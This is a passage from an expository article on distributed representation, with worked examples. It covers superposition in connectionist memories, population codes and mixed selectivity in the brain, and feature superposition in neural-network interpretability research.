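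The model uses the delta rule rather than simply adding outer products. The rule changes each weight in proportion to the receiving unit's error and the sending unit's activity, so nothing changes if the output is already right. It can also remove the crosstalk in the example with four inputs. Suppose the memory stores only the first pair and then learns (1, 1, 1, −1)/2 with output (2, 6). Before learning, this input produces (2, 1), so the error is (0, 5). A full correction makes the new pair exact but changes the recall of **x**₁ from (4, 2) to (4, 4.5). If training then alternates between the pairs, the error on the first pair shrinks to a quarter of its size with each round, from 2.5 to about 0.6 after the first. The weights converge to 2, 2, 2 and 2 for the first output unit and 8/3, 8/3, 8/3 and −4 for the second. These weights recall both pairs exactly although the inputs overlap,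 so superposition in the weights doesn't have to cause errors.

McClelland and Rumelhart found the same with larger patterns. They trained a 24-unit module on distorted versions of three visual patterns, for dogs, cats and bagels, each paired with a name. The dog and cat patterns had a correlation of 0.5. After 50 examples of each, the module produced the right visual pattern when given any of the names, and the right name when given any of the visual patterns. When given a fragment common to the dog and cat patterns, it produced a blend of the two.

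In another simulation, the module was trained on 50 dogs, each a random distortion of one prototype and each with a different random name. It learned the prototype, which was never presented, and responded to it more strongly than to any distorted version, but it learned no link between the prototype and any name. The composite therefore came to represent a general pattern that no single experience had supplied, and lost most of the detail of individual dogs.

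In this model, the delta rule can store a set of patterns perfectly only if the input to each unit can be predicted from a weighted sum of the other units' activities. Cues also have to be more specific as more patterns are stored. If only one is stored, activating any single unit can retrieve a faint copy of the whole pattern, but with several, the cue generally has to include a larger part of the pattern.

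### Equipotentiality

*Distributed vs. local representation* lists equipotentiality as another sense of distribution. The word comes from the neuropsychologist Karl Lashley, who used it for the ability of one part of a brain area to take over the work of the rest. Applied to representation, it means each part of the resource can represent the whole item, though less clearly. The standard example is a hologram, since a fragment of the plate still shows the entire scene.

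Superposition does not guarantee that part of a memory will be enough to recall its contents. If the original memory, with weights 3, 3, 1, 1 and 4, 4, −2, −2, loses the connections from its second and fourth input units, the input **x**₁ produces (2, 1), the correct output at half strength. If it loses the connections from the third and fourth units instead, **x**₁ and **x**₂ both produce (3, 4), an equal mixture of the two stored outputs. Half of this memory is enough only if it includes the connections that distinguish one input from the other. Conversely, part of a shelf of identical manuscripts is enough without superposition, because any copy preserves the whole text and none has to store another text in the same ink.

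### Degrees of sharing

Van Gelder accepts that superposition comes in degrees. Two contents may share all of their resources or only some of them, and a resource may serve two contents or thousands. Dawson adds that the number of contents a given resource can hold is also a matter of degree. He cites the Hopfield network, in which every unit is connected to every other, and puts its capacity on the order of 0.18 memories per unit, or about 18 for 100 units. (The usual estimate for random patterns is nearer to 14.)

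The degree of sharing also depends on what counts as a resource. In the coarse code with 400 circular zones, two dots more than a zone's diameter apart activate no units in common, so their positions share no resources if only active units count. If inactive units also count, because their inactivity helps to locate a dot, the two positions share all 400 units. But by that criterion Thorpe's sixteen-unit code would also be fully shared, although it is the standard example of a local code. The definition therefore needs a stricter rule for when a unit takes part in representing something than that it belongs to the same group.

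Counting individual weights raises a different problem, because the count depends on how one describes the input. In the memory with orthogonal inputs, both pairs use all eight weights. But one could describe the input by how much of **x**₁ and how much of **x**₂ it contains, instead of by the activity of each unit. In these coordinates the first pair has two weights of its own, 4 and 2, and the second pair has another two, 2 and 6. The pairs no longer share weights, although the memory behaves as before. Van Gelder can reply that the physical connections are the resources, and that damage affects connections rather than coordinates. The reply is reasonable for a brain or a chip, but it means that distribution depends on the hardware as well as the code.

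Browne (1996), in *Measuring distribution in distributed representations*, notes that people often use the concept without a formal measure, and proposes one for the hidden layer of a feed-forward network with binary inputs. A hidden layer lies between input and output, and in a feed-forward network activity passes in one direction only. The measure can be used to compare the hidden layers of such networks, but a hologram or a set of weights would need its own.

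### Do semantic networks share resources too?

Van Gelder was confident that defining distribution as superposition excludes very many kinds of representation but covers nearly all the standard cases. Dawson doubts that the definition separates connectionist from classical theories. In one influential connectionist model, most units stand for features, and a concept is a set of features. Different concepts share features, so their representations share resources. But classical theories also represent concepts as lists of features, and in a semantic network "canary" and "robin" can both link to the same node for "has wings". If sharing features is enough for superposition, these classical schemes are distributed too.

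Andy Clark (1993), in *Superpositional connectionism*, answers a similar criticism from Marinov. Clark agrees that classical systems can break concepts into small features, and that some, such as ID3, a program that builds decision trees from examples, also learn from statistics. He thinks connectionism is distinctive because its networks create whole systems of such features and superpose many representations in the same storage. This difference may not show while a system solves the problem it was built for, but it appears during learning, when the system later trains on a new task, or when it trains on several tasks at once.

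Clark's test distinguishes the two kinds of storage when a semantic network is compared with the worked memory. Adding a link from "canary" to "sings" in a semantic network leaves the link from "robin" to "has wings" unchanged, whereas adding a second pair to the memory's weights changed the recall of the first from (4, 2) to (4, 4.5), until further training corrected it. The test would miss the memory with orthogonal inputs, though, because the second pair uses all the same weights but leaves the first pair intact. Clark's reply also mainly concerns how a network stores what it learns, so Dawson's point still holds for activity patterns made up of shared features.

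The objection matters less to Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, who regarded distributed representations as a way to implement semantic networks. It is a problem for van Gelder because he wanted a category that excluded all symbolic schemes, and he argued in the thesis that distributed schemes are essentially incompatible with symbolic ones.

### Haugeland's alternative

The superposition definition concerns how items correspond to resources, as do the other definitions that van Gelder considered in 1991 and in *Defining "Distributed Representation"* (1992). His encyclopedia entry cites the philosopher John Haugeland for an alternative to such definitions.

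In "Representational Genera", Haugeland asks what makes sentences and pictures different kinds of representation, and whether distributed representation is another kind. Martin Roth summarises the main argument in his blog post *Haugeland on Representational Genera*. Haugeland thinks that the contents of sentences and pictures differ in structure, whereas on the usual view a sentence and a picture can have the same content and differ only in how they represent it. The sentence "the Earth is round" picks out an object and attributes a property to it. A silhouette of the Earth represents a pattern of light and dark from some viewpoint. The silhouette is wrong if the Earth is as bright as its background, but the sentence can still be true. Getting from one to the other takes background knowledge, because each leaves out much of what the other represents.

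If distributed representation is a kind in this sense, its contents must have a structure of their own, and counting shared weights won't reveal that structure. One might say that the eight-weight memory represents an entire mapping from inputs to outputs, including inputs it never learned, rather than two separate facts. A reader of Roth's post objected that much depends on the meaning of "content". A picture and a sentence can refer to the same object. Haugeland explains in a footnote that he means the object as the representation presents it. This makes his claim easier to defend but harder to compare with van Gelder's, because van Gelder takes the represented items for granted in his definition.

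### Which part stands for which item?

Accepting van Gelder's definition means accepting that one state can have many contents at once, and that there may be no fact about which part of the state stands for which item. In the eight-weight memory, the connection from the first input unit to the first output unit has a weight of 3. The first pair contributed 2 and the second contributed 1, but nothing in the connection records that split. If the connection breaks, the first output unit's response falls by 1.5 for both inputs, from 4 to 2.5 for **x**₁ and from 2 to 0.5 for **x**₂.

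The weights don't determine which pairs the memory learned. Learning to answer (1, 1, 0, 0) with (6, 8) and (0, 0, 1, 1) with (2, −4) would produce the same eight weights. Someone who knows the original inputs can split the matrix into one contribution from each pair, but without those inputs there are infinitely many ways to split it. Van Gelder regards the assumption that representations share certain properties of their contents as a common source of confusion about distribution. This assumption can lead people to expect two separate memories to have two separate vehicles.

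## Population codes in the brain

Van Gelder's definition concerns many contents that share one resource. When neuroscientists describe a population code, they usually start with one content, such as the direction of an arm movement, and many neurons whose activity depends on it. Each neuron responds to a broad range of directions, and its response to the same direction varies each time, so a precise estimate of the direction has to combine the activity of many neurons.

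### Tuning curves and noise

Neurons send signals as brief electrical pulses called spikes, and a cell's firing rate is its number of spikes per second. A tuning curve gives the cell's average firing rate for each value of some quantity, and the value with the highest rate is the cell's preferred value. In the motor cortex, which helps to control movement, tuning curves for direction often have the shape of a cosine wave:

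*f*(θ) = *b* + *k* cos(θ − θ₀)

Here θ is the direction of movement and θ₀ is the cell's preferred direction. The rate is *b* + *k* for a movement in the preferred direction, *b* − *k* for one in the opposite direction, and *b* for one at right angles.

A single cell of this kind is a poor guide to direction. If *b* is 20 and *k* is 10, a rate of 25 fits a movement 60 degrees to either side of the preferred direction. Noise adds to the ambiguity. A common model treats spikes as a Poisson process, in which the variance of the spike count equals its mean. A cell that averages 25 spikes in a second then has a standard deviation of 5, so counts of 20 and 30 are both ordinary, even though 20 is the average for a movement at a right angle to the preferred direction and 30 is the average for the preferred direction itself. The broad, overlapping tuning is the same idea as coarse coding, with graded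 and unreliable cells instead of units that are either on or off.

### Movement direction in the motor cortex

In an experiment published in 1986, Apostolos Georgopoulos, Andrew Schwartz and Ronald Kettner trained rhesus monkeys to reach for lit buttons. The monkey first held down a button in front of it at shoulder height for at least a second. Then one of eight other buttons lit up, and the monkey got a drink for pushing it. These buttons were each 12.5 centimetres from the first and spaced roughly evenly around it in three dimensions. The researchers measured each cell's firing rate from when the target lit up until the movement ended, and for most cells they recorded eight movements in each direction.

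They studied 282 cells that were active when the monkey moved its arm. The cosine formula, with the angle between movement and preferred direction in place of θ − θ₀, fitted 224 of them (79.4%). Another 41 showed no significant difference between directions, and the remaining 17 varied with direction in some other way. One typical cell had a *b* of about 17.4 and a *k* of about 17.3, so its fitted rate ranged from almost zero to about 35 spikes per second. The researchers found no cells that responded to only one or two neighbouring directions. The preferred directions of the 224 tuned cells covered the whole range.

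To estimate a movement from these cells, they computed what they called the population vector. Each cell contributes an arrow along its preferred direction, with a length equal to its firing rate minus its own *b*. If the rate is below *b*, the arrow points the opposite way. The population vector is the sum of all the arrows:

**P** = Σ (*r*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ) **c**ᵢ

where *r*ᵢ is the rate of cell *i* and **c**ᵢ is an arrow of length 1 in its preferred direction.

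The angle between the population vector and the movement averaged 15.8 degrees across the eight movement directions, ranging from 7.2 to 21.9. The average error was 30.4 degrees for a second monkey, which supplied only 12 tuned cells. When the researchers picked 12 cells at random from the first monkey's 224, the error was 29.7 degrees, so the small number of cells is enough to explain the second monkey's larger error. Georgopoulos, Kettner and Schwartz (1988), in *Primate motor cortex and free arm movements to visual targets*, later described such a code for 475 tuned cells.

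The population vector also predicts movements that have not yet begun. In an earlier two-dimensional task, Georgopoulos and his colleagues computed it every 20 milliseconds from when the target lit up until the reach began, and it already pointed in roughly the direction of the coming reach. Monkeys trained to wait up to three seconds before moving showed the same effect during the wait. The activity therefore cannot result only from the arm's motion.

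The evidence has two weaknesses. The cells were recorded one at a time, so the "population" combines responses from different trials and omits any noise the cells share on a given trial. Motor cortex activity also varies with the hand's position, its speed and the force it exerts. A good fit to direction therefore does not show that direction is what the cells encode, since a cell tuned to a correlated quantity might fit nearly as well.

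### A population vector from four cells

Suppose that four cells prefer 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, and that each fires at 20 + 10 cos(d) spikes per second, where d is the angle between the movement and the cell's preferred direction. For a movement at 30 degrees, their rates are 28.66, 25, 11.34 and 15. Each cell contributes a vector in its preferred direction, with a length equal to its rate. The cells that prefer 0 and 180 degrees together contribute 28.66 − 11.34 = 17.32 along the horizontal axis, and the other two contribute 25 − 15 = 10 along the vertical axis. The sum, (17.32, 10), points to 30 degrees. The baseline of 20 cancels because the preferred directions are evenly spaced.

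Noise can shift the estimate slightly. If the first cell fires 26 spikes in one second instead of 28.7, the vector becomes (14.7, 10) and points to about 34 degrees. Damage can shift it much further. If the second cell falls silent, the vertical part drops to 0 − 15 = −15 and the estimate swings to about −41 degrees, an error of 71 degrees. The error is so large because the decoder treats silence as a very low firing rate, which counts heavily against 90 degrees. If the decoder subtracted the baseline from the other cells' rates and left the silent cell out, it would estimate about 16 degrees.

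With 100 evenly spaced cells of the same kind, silencing the cell that prefers 90 degrees shifts the estimate only from 30 to about 27.5 degrees. Population codes with many cells are robust, much as van Gelder argued about extended representations in general.

The population vector's accuracy also depends on how evenly the cells' preferred directions are spaced. If a fifth cell also prefers 90 degrees, the population vector (with the baseline subtracted) points to about 41 degrees instead of 30 even without noise, because that direction now counts twice. A decoder that chooses the direction whose predicted rates best match the observed ones would still give 30 degrees. Errors in the population vector may therefore come from the decoding method as well as from the cells.

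### How precise can an estimate be?

Fisher information measures how precisely any method could estimate the direction from the spikes. For independent Poisson cells that someone observes for a time *T*, it is

*I*(θ) = *T* Σ *f*ᵢ′(θ)² / *f*ᵢ(θ)

where *f*ᵢ′(θ) is the slope of cell *i*'s tuning curve at θ. A steep slope means that a small change in direction changes the rate a lot. The division by *f*ᵢ(θ) is there because the variance of a Poisson count equals its mean, so cells that fire faster are also noisier. According to a result called the Cramér–Rao bound, no unbiased estimator, meaning one that is right on average, can have a variance smaller than 1/*I*(θ).

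For one second of activity from the four cells and a movement at 30 degrees, the terms are as follows.

| Preferred direction | Average rate | Slope, per radian | Fisher information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 28.7 | −5.0 | 0.87 |
| 90° | 25.0 | 8.7 | 3.00 |
| 180° | 11.3 | 5.0 | 2.20 |
| 270° | 15.0 | −8.7 | 5.00 |

The most active cell is the least informative because, near the top of its tuning curve, a small change in direction hardly alters its rate. The cell that prefers 270 degrees fires at only 15 spikes per second, but it is more informative because it is on a steep part of its curve and has less noise. The terms add up to about 11.1, so the standard deviation of an unbiased estimate is at least 1/√11.1 ≈ 0.30 radians, or about 17 degrees. The population vector comes close to this, with a standard deviation of about 18 degrees, assuming small errors. It would do worse with narrowly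 tuned cells that also had a substantial background rate, because it would add in the noise of many cells that carry almost no information about the direction.

With 100 evenly spaced cells, the bound falls to about 3.5 degrees. For independent cells, the information grows in proportion to their number, so the error falls with the square root of that number. Zhang and Sejnowski used this sort of bound to work out how tuning width affects accuracy.

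Real neurons share some of their noise, which the formula above leaves out. If this noise shifts all the rates by the same amount, the opposing arrows in the population vector cancel it. But if it changes the rates just as a small change in the direction of movement would, no decoder can tell the two apart, and adding cells with the same noise doesn't help.

### Mixed selectivity

Cells in the prefrontal cortex, an area at the front of the brain involved in flexible behaviour, often have no simple tuning curve for a single quantity. For example, a cell may respond to a certain object, but more strongly in one task than in another. Neuroscientists call this mixed selectivity. In *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks*, Rigotti, Barak and colleagues (2013) argued that mixed selectivity is useful, although it makes single cells hard to interpret.

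They analysed recordings from monkeys that had to remember two objects and the order in which they appeared. In one version of the task, the monkeys then saw a second sequence and had to recognise whether it matched the first. In the other, they saw three objects at once and had to look at the two original ones in the right order. Twelve possible sequences and two versions of the task gave 24 conditions.

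The type of mixing affects what a linear readout can compute. In the earlier pair of units, one is on for green things and the other for squares. Their four possible patterns, (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), are the corners of a square in a plane. There are 16 ways to assign "yes" or "no" to these patterns, and a linear readout can carry out 14 of them. The exceptions are exclusive-or (XOR), which is "yes" for things that are green or square but not both, and its opposite. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart met the same obstacle with pairs of dots.

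A third unit that adds the first two has linear mixed selectivity, and it doesn't help, because the four patterns still lie in a plane. A third unit that is on only for green squares responds to the combination in a way that no sum of the separate features can reproduce. The patterns become (0, 0, 0), (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 1), which do not lie in a plane, so a linear readout can carry out all 16 classifications. For example, weights of 1, 1 and −2 with a threshold of 0.5 compute the XOR. Like the letter-pair units for *wig* and *leg*, the third unit makes the answer available to a linear readout without adding information.

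Rigotti and colleagues measured dimensionality by estimating how many of the possible yes-or-no classifications of the 24 conditions a linear readout could perform. This count grows exponentially with the number of dimensions that the patterns span, so they could estimate the dimensionality from it. With enough cells, the estimate came close to the maximum. In another test, they altered the responses so that each cell's average activity was the same in both versions of the task, and a decoder could still identify the version from the whole population.

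When the monkeys made errors, the dimensionality collapsed, although a decoder could still identify the objects the monkeys had seen. The monkeys seem to have kept the separate facts but lost the nonlinear combinations needed to act on them. But this link is a correlation, and a lapse of attention, for example, might have both reduced the dimensionality and separately caused the errors.

### Many dimensions or few?

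High dimensionality makes a code flexible enough to support every possible classification, but a low-dimensional code tends to generalise better. *Neural representational geometries reflect behavioral differences in monkeys and recurrent neural networks* illustrates this with red and blue circles and triangles. If colour and shape lie along two perpendicular directions, a linear decoder trained to separate red circles from red triangles will also separate blue ones without training on them. In a random high-dimensional arrangement, the separation learned on red shapes may not carry over to blue ones.

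In *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex*, Wójcik, Stroud and colleagues (2026) tracked this trade-off while two macaques learned an XOR rule from scratch. On each trial, a monkey saw a colour (blue or green) and then a shape (a square or a diamond). Only a blue square or a green diamond brought a reward. The monkeys only had to keep their gaze fixed, and as they learned, they increasingly looked away early when no reward was coming. The researchers recorded from 376 prefrontal cells, beginning with the first session.

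Early in learning, linear decoders could read colour, shape and their XOR from the activity, and individual cells responded to random mixtures of these variables. By the last stage, decoding of colour and shape had declined, as had decoding of the shapes' width, which never affected the reward, but decoding of the XOR had not. The three binary features give eight stimuli, which can be divided into two groups of four in 35 ways. Average decoding accuracy across these divisions also fell. When new stimuli followed the same rule, their activity patterns came to align with the old ones along a shared axis.

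In this study a drop in dimensionality accompanied success, whereas in the 2013 study it accompanied errors. The two results are compatible because the XOR task requires only one distinction, and a single dimension is enough if it carries that distinction directly. A cell tuned to the XOR is still nonlinear, because no sum of a colour response and a shape response would produce its tuning. Learning reduced the random variety of the mixtures. However, the electrodes moved between sessions, so the study compares different samples of cells and doesn't show how any one cell changed.

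Results from other recordings differ. *More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity in the Dorsolateral Prefrontal than Posterior Parietal Cortex* reports only limited nonlinear selectivity in both areas, though more in the prefrontal one. In *Rarely categorical, always high-dimensional*, Posani, Wang and colleagues (2024) analysed nearly 14,000 neurons from 43 cortical regions of mice that turned a wheel to move an image to the centre of a screen. They found that cells within a region fell into groups with similar response profiles only in primary sensory areas. In every region, a linear readout could solve more than 90% of the maximum possible number of classifications.

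These mice had presumably learned their task well, so learning does not always leave a low-dimensional code. The result also depends on how dimensionality is measured. When Posani and colleagues measured it by how the activity's variance is spread, it rose from sensory to cognitive regions, while the readout's success hardly changed. In monkeys that sorted stimuli into categories, dimensionality instead fell on the way to the prefrontal cortex. Mixed selectivity may well be widespread, but its randomness and dimensionality seem to depend on the task, the area and the stage of learning.

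### Faces and objects in the temporal lobe

*Distributed and Overlapping Representations of Faces and Objects in Ventral Temporal Cortex* (Haxby, Gobbini and colleagues, 2001) applied the idea of a population response to object recognition. The ventral temporal cortex, on the underside of the brain, contains one area that responds most strongly to faces and another that responds most strongly to places. Haxby and colleagues proposed that every face or object evokes a pattern of responses over a wide expanse of this cortex, and that weak responses are as much a part of the pattern as strong ones. Another view is that each such area is a module specialised for its category.

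Six people looked at faces, cats, houses, chairs, scissors, shoes, bottles and scrambled images in a functional MRI scanner. The scanner recorded changes in blood oxygen in voxels, which were blocks of tissue about 3.5 millimetres across, each containing many neurons. The researchers split each person's data into odd and even runs. They counted chairs as correctly distinguished from shoes, for example, if the chair pattern from the even runs correlated better with the odd-run chair pattern than with the shoe pattern. This method was right in 96% of comparisons, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

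The researchers then removed every voxel that responded most strongly to either of the two categories in a comparison. Accuracy fell only to 94%. Even within the small region that responded most strongly to faces, the pattern identified the category in 83% of comparisons, and accuracy was above chance for every category except shoes. In a reanalysis of older data, patterns for photographs also matched patterns for line drawings of the same category, so simple properties such as brightness don't explain the result.

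Haxby and colleagues compare this to colour vision, where whether a strong response in red-green cells goes with an orange or a violet appearance depends on small responses in yellow-blue cells. The weaker responses also helped to determine the answer in the four-cell example.

Later studies mostly confirm that the information is there. Hanson, Matsuka and Haxby (2004), in *Combinatorial codes in ventral temporal lobe for object recognition*, trained an artificial network to classify the voxel patterns. The network classified new data correctly 83% of the time and relied on largely the same voxels for all categories. *Multidimensional Feature Tuning in Category Selective Areas of Human Visual Cortex* tested whether weakly selective voxels had produced such results, and found that even strongly selective voxels were tuned to several dimensions.

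It is less clear whether these patterns rule out specialised modules. Mona Spiridon and Nancy Kanwisher reached a contrary conclusion from similar data in 2002. Cowell and Cottrell later trained a single network model on six categories of images, and analyses of its activity gave results consistent with both studies, so the same underlying code can produce both sets of findings. Voxels are also far too coarse to show how single neurons behave, and highly selective cells could be scattered among others in the same voxel.

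In *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2026) distinguish a response that carries information about a feature from one that makes the information available to other processes in the brain. Haxby's comparisons are direct evidence only of the first. The 2001 paper leaves open how some brain injuries can impair face recognition in particular if every part of the region carries information about several categories.

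### Differences from the connectionist definitions

In the motor cortex example, many cells represent each direction and each cell helps to represent many directions, so the code fits the 1986 definition. It fits van Gelder's stricter definition less well, because the population represents one direction at a time. Connectionists mainly wanted to explain how a network stores many items and generalises from one to another, whereas researchers who study population codes usually ask how accurately many noisy cells specify one quantity.

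To compute the population vector, a researcher needs to know each cell's preferred direction as well as its firing rate. If the preferred directions assigned to the first two cells in the four-cell example are swapped, the same rates yield 45 degrees instead of 30. A connectionist network, by contrast, has no separate list of preferences. Learning adjusts the outgoing weights until each pattern has the right effects, and no part of the network has to compute a direction explicitly. This leaves open whether the brain itself decodes its population codes.

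Studies of mixed selectivity and of object patterns are closer to the connectionist view because they examine how the same cells represent many variables. They also overlap with interpretability research. In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026) observe that a network with more features than neurons typically has units that respond to several unrelated features, and they equate this with mixed selectivity. But the mixing in their model is linear, because each neuron's activity is a weighted sum of features. A linear readout of these neurons can compute only what a linear readout of the features could, so the mixing saves neurons but does not let a linear readout compute the XOR. The nonlinear mixing that Rigotti and colleagues studied does, but it needs extra dimensions.

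## Features as directions in interpretability research

A network would be easy to interpret if each of its units responded to one recognisable feature. Elhage and colleagues found some units like this in image classifiers, such as curve detectors, but they seem to be rare in large language models. Interpretability researchers have therefore looked for other natural parts, and they commonly take these to be directions in activation space, each of which can involve many units.

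### The linear representation hypothesis

On this view, a layer's activity vector **h** is a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by the value of its feature:

**h** = *f*₁**w**₁ + *f*₂**w**₂ + … + *f*ₙ**w**ₙ

Here *f*ᵢ is the value of feature *i* in the current input and **w**ᵢ is its direction. Suppose a layer has two units, green has the direction (0.6, 0.8) and square has the direction (0.8, −0.6). A green square produces the activity (1.4, 0.2). Both units respond to both features, but the dot product of this activity with the green direction is 1.4 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 1, which is the value of green.

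The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that networks represent features as directions in activity space. Only the step from features to activities has to be linear. For example, whether a picture shows a square is a complicated function of its pixels, and earlier layers may need many nonlinear steps to compute it.

Word embeddings gave researchers an early reason to believe the hypothesis that features are directions. The vector for "king", minus the vector for "man", plus the vector for "woman", is close to the vector for "queen", as if gender and royalty each had a direction. In *From superposition to sparse codes*, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) tried something similar with an image network. They gave it a picture of an elephant, a picture of a pink ball and a picture of both, and the activity vectors for the first two pictures added up to roughly the vector for the third.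 Over ten examples, the match was significantly better than a baseline when they used activity vectors, but not when they used raw pixels.

There is also a theoretical reason to expect features to be directions, since a single unit in the next layer can pick out a feature that has its own direction. Elhage and colleagues think that nonlinear codes are possible but usually inefficient. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the field, separates the weak claim that some features have directions from the strong claim that all do. The theory of superposition needs only the weak claim.

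### The toy models

A space with *m* dimensions has room for only *m* directions at right angles to each other. If the angles only have to be close to right angles, the number of possible directions grows exponentially with *m*. According to the superposition hypothesis, trained networks represent more features than they have dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. The overlap causes interference. When one feature is active, the readouts for features that overlap with it include some of its value.

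Elhage and colleagues tested this in small networks whose features they had defined themselves. Each input is a list **x** of *n* feature values. A value is 0 with probability *S*, the sparsity, and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. A matrix *W* turns the list into *m* activities, where *m* is smaller than *n*, and the same matrix turns the activities back into an estimate of the features:

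**h** = *W***x**

**x**′ = ReLU(*W*ᵀ**h** + **b**)

Each column of *W* is the direction of one feature. ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0, and **b** is a list of learned constants, called biases, that the network adds. Training reduces the squared error of the estimate, with more weight on features that the researchers marked as important.

In one experiment, the network had 20 features and 5 units, and each feature was 30% less important than the one before. A version without ReLU learned the five most important features and ignored the rest, however rarely features were active. The version with ReLU did the same when features were often active, but when they were rarely active, it represented additional features along overlapping directions. As features became less frequently active, the first overlaps to appear were between pairs of features whose directions were exact negatives of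 each other.

Representing another feature reduces the error on that feature, but overlap increases the error on others. Without ReLU, the added error always outweighs the gain from going beyond *m* features. With ReLU, an active feature that pushes an absent feature's readout below zero adds no error, because ReLU returns the correct value of 0. Two features with opposite directions push each other's readouts below zero, so they interfere only when both are active.

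The best solution can change abruptly, even with only two features and one unit. Suppose each feature is independently on (1) with probability *p* and otherwise off (0). The network can represent the first feature and always report 0 for the second, which gives an average squared error of *p*. Or it can give the features the directions +1 and −1. This fails only when both are on, because they cancel and the network misses both, so the average error is 2*p*². Sharing the unit is better if *p* is less than ½. If errors on the second feature count only a tenth as much, the weighted errors are 0.1*p* and 1.1*p*², and sharing is better only if *p* is below about 0.09. As *p* falls below the threshold, the best weight for the second feature jumps from 0 to −1.

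Elhage and colleagues call this jump a phase change and found it both in their calculations and in trained networks, but the calculations compare only a few candidate solutions. In a comment published with the paper, Tom McGrath reported another regime. When both features are important and often active, the network may give both a weight of about 0.7, so the unit responds to either one without distinguishing them.

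### Geometric arrangements

To study larger networks, Elhage and colleagues gave 400 equally important and equally sparse features to a network with 30 units. They measured how much of a dimension each feature received:

*D*ᵢ = ‖**w**ᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (**ŵ**ᵢ · **w**ⱼ)²

where **ŵ**ᵢ is **w**ᵢ scaled to length 1. A feature at right angles to all the others has a dimensionality of 1, and each feature in an opposite pair has a dimensionality of 1/(1 + 1) = ½. The trained features clustered at a few fractions because they had formed small, regular groups.

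| Arrangement | Features | Dimensions | Share of each feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 |
| Square antiprism | 8 | 3 | 3/8 |

Different groups of features occupied dimensions at right angles to each other, so features interfered only within their own group. The shapes resemble solutions to the Thomson problem, which asks how electrons on a sphere spread out as they repel each other. Elhage and colleagues suspect that these shapes are partly peculiar to their model. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Scherlis and colleagues (2022) found that a model with a quadratic output instead of ReLU can favour one large group of overlapping features over many small ones.

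Features in real data also differ in how often they occur and which others they occur with. When the researchers made one feature in a pentagon more common, the other four moved away from it. When they made it rare enough, the network dropped it and arranged the other four as two opposite pairs. Features that tended to occur together were at right angles if there was room, and otherwise side by side. If there was very little room, the network merged two such features into one direction. Features that never occurred together tended to point in opposite directions.

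### Five features in a plane

In the pentagon, five features have directions of length 1 in a plane, 72 degrees apart. Neighbouring directions have a dot product of cos 72° ≈ 0.31, and the other pairs cos 144° ≈ −0.81. The table shows the dot product of the activity vector with each direction, and the output after subtracting 0.31 and applying ReLU.

| Active features | Stage | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
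|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dot product | 1.00 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| 1 | Output | 0.69 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | Dot product | 1.31 | 1.31 | −0.50 | −1.62 | −0.50 |
| 1 and 2 | Output | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 | Dot product | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| 1 and 3 | Output | 0 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When only feature 1 is active, 0.31 of its value leaks onto each neighbour. The threshold removes the leak but shrinks the true value from 1 to 0.69. A network can compensate by making all the directions about 20% longer and raising the threshold to match. Trained networks do something similar, which is why the pentagons Elhage and colleagues found did not lie exactly on a circle of radius 1. The threshold also hides weak features, because with directions of length 1, a feature with a value of 0.3 would produce no output.

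When two neighbouring features are active, the readout recovers both, because each leaks enough into the other's reading to offset the threshold. When features 1 and 3 are active, the readout misses both and reports only feature 2, which is inactive. Changing the threshold would not fix this, because the directions of features 1 and 3 add up to 0.62 times the direction of feature 2, so the activity is exactly what feature 2 would produce at a value of 0.62. No decoder can distinguish these two inputs if features can take any value between 0 and 1, but if features can only be on or off, a decoder could use the length of the vector to tell the pair from feature 2 alone.

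Sparsity makes this error rare. If each feature is independently active with probability *p*, an input with exactly two active features that are not neighbours is *p*/(1 − *p*) times as likely as an input with exactly one active feature. At *p* = 0.05, the activity level at which the toy models formed a regular pentagon, the error occurs once for every 19 inputs with a single active feature. At *p* = 0.5, the two cases are equally common.

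### What later theory adds

The pentagon minimizes the total overlap between features, measured as the sum of squared dot products over all ordered pairs of different directions. For *n* directions of length 1 in *m* dimensions, this sum is at least *n*(*n* − *m*)/*m*. For five directions in a plane the bound is 7.5, which the pentagon attains. Another arrangement can change which features overlap, but it cannot reduce the total.

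Ivanitskiy and colleagues asked when the toy model's readout correctly identifies which features are active, if each feature is either on or off. One of their examples has 50 features in 25 dimensions, and the overlap between every pair of directions is either 1/7 or −1/7. Their theorem guarantees a correct answer for every set of up to three active features. The readout also works for many larger sets, including one with six features, because positive and negative overlaps partly cancel. In general, with suitable directions, the worst-case guarantee holds for on the order of √*m* active features. If features are active at random, the readout almost always succeeds with up to about *m*/log *n* of them.

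*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) separates two claims that the linear representation hypothesis tends to combine: that the activity vector is a weighted sum of feature directions, and that a linear readout can recover each feature's value from that vector. If at most *k* of *n* features are active at once, a number of units proportional to *k*² log *n* is enough for both claims to hold within a fixed error. For a fixed *k*, the number of features can therefore grow exponentially with the number of units.

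Overlap between correlated features can be useful, although most of this theory treats overlap as harmful noise. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026), a network trained to compress and reconstruct sets of words gave "Christmas" a value of only 0.2, instead of the correct 1, when it was the only active feature. When the word appeared with others in the test data, interference from related words moved its value closer to 1 in 81% of cases.

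These results concern artificial features or guarantees about what a layer could hold. Evidence that large trained networks use superposition is less direct. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes a prediction from toy models that error should be inversely proportional to a layer's width when many features overlap. In open language models, error was inversely proportional to width raised to the power of 0.91, close to the predicted 1. But that analysis treats each word or word fragment as a feature and examines only the output layer, so it supports the hypothesis only for that layer.

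### Composition and superposition

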